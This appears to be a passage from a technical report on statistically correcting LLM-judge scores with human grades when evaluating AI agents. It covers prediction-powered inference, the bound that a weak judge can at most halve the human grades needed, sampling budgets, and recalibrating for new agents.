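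Some operators try to correct a presumed bias, such as a preference for long answers, without measuring the judge's errors. This can backfire if the preference is justified. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this kind of correction on sets of seven answers ranked by GPT-4. The method found 58% of the top two answers without a length correction and 52% with it, because GPT-4's ranking favoured detail. The correction also made the results worse on a set of summaries, where people had given longer ones higher scores.

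### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't need s or c. The operator takes the judge's average on many outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge on a few:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human − judge) on the small set

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 of an agent's market reports and passes 60% of them. People and the judge both grade another 100, chosen at random from the same pool. The judge passes 62 of these, the people pass 50, and they disagree on 20, so the judge passed 16 reports that the people failed and failed 4 that the people passed. Its pass rate was 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 0.60 + (0.50 − 0.62) = 0.48.

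The estimate has two sources of sampling error:

- The judge's average on 1,000 reports has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 = 0.00024.
- The difference between human and judge is 1 or −1 on 20 reports and 0 on the other 80, so its average square is 0.20. Subtracting the square of its mean (0.12² = 0.0144) leaves 0.1856, and dividing by 100 reports gives 0.00186.

The total is 0.0021, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.046. With the 100 human grades alone, the standard error would have been 0.050, so the 1,000 machine judgments helped about as much as 19 more human grades would have. A million machine judgments would lower the standard error only to 0.043, because nearly all of the error comes from the 100 reports that people checked.

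The judge's average may deserve less weight than this method gives it. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adds a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set)

When λ is 0, the operator ignores the judge, and when it is 1, this is the original method. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, and here it is about 0.58. Applying each method to the example gives:

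| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.60 | 0.015, but about 12 points too high |
| People alone | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Formula with s and c | 0.47 | about 0.07 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.48 | 0.046 |
| The same with the best λ | 0.49 | 0.040 |

The formula with s and c does worse than ignoring the judge, because it requires estimating two error rates from 100 reports and then dividing by 0.6. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as that formula. They also proved that with pass-or-fail grades, no method can be more precise than the version with the best λ without further information.

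They then tried the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models, using 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per pair, to correct two judges. Without correction, the 90% ranges for three of the six combinations of judge and pair never contained the true result in 1,000 repetitions. The best corrected ranges contained it about as often as they should, but were 27 to 30 points wide. By the usual formula, the human votes alone would give a narrower range of about 23 to 26 points. The judges were so weak that they seem to have added nothing.

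The correction also requires people to grade a random sample, which the operator can't use to improve the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the method is valid only if the judge's predictions are independent of the human-checked data. An operator who rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge matches the 100 human grades will make it look more accurate than it is. The sample also can't be tiny. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than human grades alone when there are very few of them, and its software won't report a result with fewer than 15.

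### Why the saving is at most half

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no better at grading than the tested model is at the task, the judge can at most halve the number of human grades needed for a given precision. This holds however many outputs the judge grades and however the operator combines the results, under these assumptions:

- Each output is either good or bad, and the human grades are correct.
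- People grade a random sample.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, with no other information about the tasks.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds.

The last assumption defines a judge that is "no better" than the model, and such a judge is weaker than the phrase suggests. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, a grader that passed every attempt would agree with people 70% of the time. The theorem therefore covers judges that agree with people no more often than this grader does.

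The proof has two steps. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, to show that the judge can multiply the value of each human grade by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then show that ρ² can't exceed ½. A version of the argument that also covers judges that give probabilities is short. Turn each verdict into r, the probability that the work is good given what the judge said. In the example of 100 reports, r is 46/62, or 74%, when the judge passes a report and 4/38, or 11%, when it fails one. Suppose someone guessed "good" with probability r and "bad" otherwise. They would be wrong with probability 2r(1 − r). Call the average of this e. The average squared error of r is half of e, and 1 − ρ² is this squared error divided by the variance of the human grades:

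1 − ρ² = (e/2) / (p(1 − p))

If the judge is no better than the agent, e is at least 1 − p. Substituting this gives

1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2p) ≥ ½

The first inequality is stricter than the headline result: the judge can multiply the value of the human grades by at most 2p, where p is the agent's success rate. This limit is 1.2 for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and 1.8 for one that succeeds 90% of the time, and it approaches 2 only for agents that almost never fail.

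Many agents fail most of their tasks, as on the Remote Labor Index. The same proof then applies with "good" and "bad" swapped, so if the judge is no more accurate than a grader that marks every output as a failure, the limit is 2(1 − p).

The theorem doesn't apply to the judge of market reports, because the judge agrees with people 80% of the time while the agent succeeds only about 50% of the time. But the judge's ρ² is only 0.38, so combining its judgments with the 100 human grades can never give more precision than about 162 human grades alone.

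Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, where experts choose between chatbots' answers. The possible gain stayed below two in nearly every case, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the tested model. On MMLU it was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

### Ways round the limit

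The most promising way around the theorem's limit is to find tasks that are easier to grade than to do. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises from two to four. An agent judge that can open files or run code could be that accurate if the requirements are already written down, but this is less likely when it grades the recommendation in Task B.

A judge that gives a probability instead of a pass or fail provides more information, but the limit of two still holds if the judge is no better than the model it grades. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities on MMLU, the gain increased for every model, but it exceeded two only for weaker models and stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

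Even very large panels of judges add little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models answer questions about how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. The 32 judges were worth about two independent votes when measured by how often they were wrong together, and 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how well their answers matched the spread of human opinion. The paper estimates that an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth at most 4 people. In small panels, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes increased the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved its accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that a panel's size matters less than whether its members' errors are related.

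Another option is to train the judge on human grades. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with people grading about 10% of the outputs. Before training, using the judge was equivalent to having 2% more human grades on one set of ratings, but 40% fewer on a set about code. Training improved both results. The human grades used for training and calibration were in addition to the 10%, so the method makes most sense for a service that can spread their cost over many agents. These results don't contradict the theorem, which counts only the grades used to correct the final score.

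### Spending a human budget

Having humans grade a random sample of outputs is the safest choice when the operator wants an average score. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated how many human grades this requires. Suppose the operator wants the precision of 200 human grades, and the judge's scores explain 70% of the variation in the human ones (ρ² = 0.7). With 2,000 judged outputs, 65 human grades are enough. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the operator would need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. For the judge of market reports, whose ρ² is 0.38, the minimum would be about 124.

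Judging isn't free, so the operator also has to decide what share of the outputs people should check. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best share for prediction-powered inference with λ fixed at 1:

share = √( (judge's cost / human's cost) × M / (V − M) )

M is the share of outputs on which judge and human disagree, and V is the variance of the human grades. In the running example, M is 0.20 and V is 0.25. If a human grade costs 16 times as much as a judge's, people should check half the outputs, and the combined estimate is no more precise than one from human grades alone on the same budget. If an expert costs $200 per report and the judge costs $1, people should check about one report in seven, and the estimate's variance is about 14% lower than with human grades alone on the same budget. A judge this inaccurate is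 therefore worth paying for only when experts cost far more than the judge.

If people check only the cases where the judge has low confidence, they can miss many of its mistakes. Suppose the judge grades 200 reports with low confidence and gets 40% of them wrong, and grades another 800 with high confidence and gets 10% of those wrong. It makes 80 mistakes in each group, so people who check only the low-confidence reports would miss half of its mistakes.

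The operator can avoid this by checking some of both and weighting the results. The optimal chance of checking a case is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, so people should check unsure cases twice as often as sure ones (√0.4 is twice √0.1). With 100 checks, they would check about 33 unsure cases, each counted as 6 cases, and 67 sure ones, each counted as 12. This lowers the variance by only about 10% compared with a random sample. Kim found that when the judge's ρ² was 0.8 on one kind of output and 0.1 on another, checking the second kind more often reduced the number of human grades needed by up to 12.9%. The reduction was barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

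Even those savings depend on knowing where the judge is likely to be wrong. A judge's stated confidence may be a poor guide to this, and a new service has no past errors to learn from. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes the sensible precaution of predicting the judge's errors with a separate model and mixing in 10% of cases chosen at random.

Doubtful cases deserve more attention when each verdict matters, for example when a developer can appeal a failed trial. A person's verdict then replaces the judge's. *READY or Not* chooses its rule for sending an agent's work to a clinician on one set of cases, freezes it, and tests it on another. An operator could set a judge's confidence threshold the same way, since the threshold may do worse on new cases than on those used to choose it.

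Splitting the work into parts may save more expert time than careful sampling. Suppose an expert needs two hours to grade a report on the Polish market and spends an hour and a half of that checking sources and arithmetic. If a program and an agent judge did those checks reliably, the same budget would pay for four times as many expert opinions on the recommendation. Agent judges may also be good at some parts and bad at others. Kim cites research in which judges' agreement with experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication, where 1 is perfect agreement. People could concentrate on the aspects where agreement is low.

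Combining separate checks can still produce the wrong overall verdict. If a report must pass ten checks and each wrongly fails good work 5% of the time, only about 60% of good reports will pass all ten (0.95¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. A report can also pass every check and still give bad advice, as happened with the rubrics that Mazeika and colleagues abandoned. Experts should therefore still grade some whole reports, so that the operator can see whether the check results predict the experts' overall verdict.

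Waiting for real outcomes takes little expert time but is slow. It can work for software, where an operator could check after six months whether maintainers had removed or had to repair a patch. For Task B, the operator would learn about only those clients who followed the advice, and by then few people would still be using the agent. The results could still help check the graders. If reports that experts accepted led to no better decisions than those they rejected, the operator should change the grading before testing the next agents.

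### Why new agents need new human grades

Measuring the judge's errors once and applying the same correction to every later agent is risky. In the example of agents A and B, a shared correction left them in the wrong order. The problem also occurred in practice when the Center for AI Safety adjusted a judge on four older Remote Labor Index agents, and the judge then passed far too much of the newer agents' work.

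Chen and colleagues also found large differences. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared answers from Claude Opus 4 with those of three other models. When people preferred the other model's answer, the judge agreed 74% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for Qwen3-235B. Each figure rests on only about 25 human votes, so some of the difference may be chance. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports that calibration substantially reduced errors on a set of programming tasks, but only for the systems to which the calibration carried over. An operator needs some human grades of a new agent's work to tell whether the calibration carries over to it.

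Replacing the judge also requires new grades. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the order of two outputs changed about 12% to 32% of verdicts, depending on the judge. A service could avoid unannounced changes to its judge by hosting one with public weights, but an old judge may become too weak to grade new agents.

Close rankings are therefore expensive. With a judge like the one in the market-report example, if two agents are 5 points apart, making that gap equal to two standard errors would take about 520 human grades per agent, plus ten times as many judged outputs. At $200 per report, the human grades would cost over $100,000 per agent. Comparing the two agents on the same tasks should reduce this cost. Dorner and colleagues give the best weights for comparing two models this way, but warn that using different weights for each pair can produce a circular ranking,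 in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The experts may also be unavailable when the next agent arrives. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of decisions that European executives face, used human experts as graders. It notes that adding newer models becomes steadily harder as the organisers lose access to those experts, and that a new group would grade somewhat differently. A service could keep some of the old agents' outputs and have each new group regrade them without being told which agent produced them. If the old group passed 50% of these outputs and the new group passes 45%, the operator can estimate how much stricter the new group is, though with 100 outputs a 5-point difference could easily be chance.
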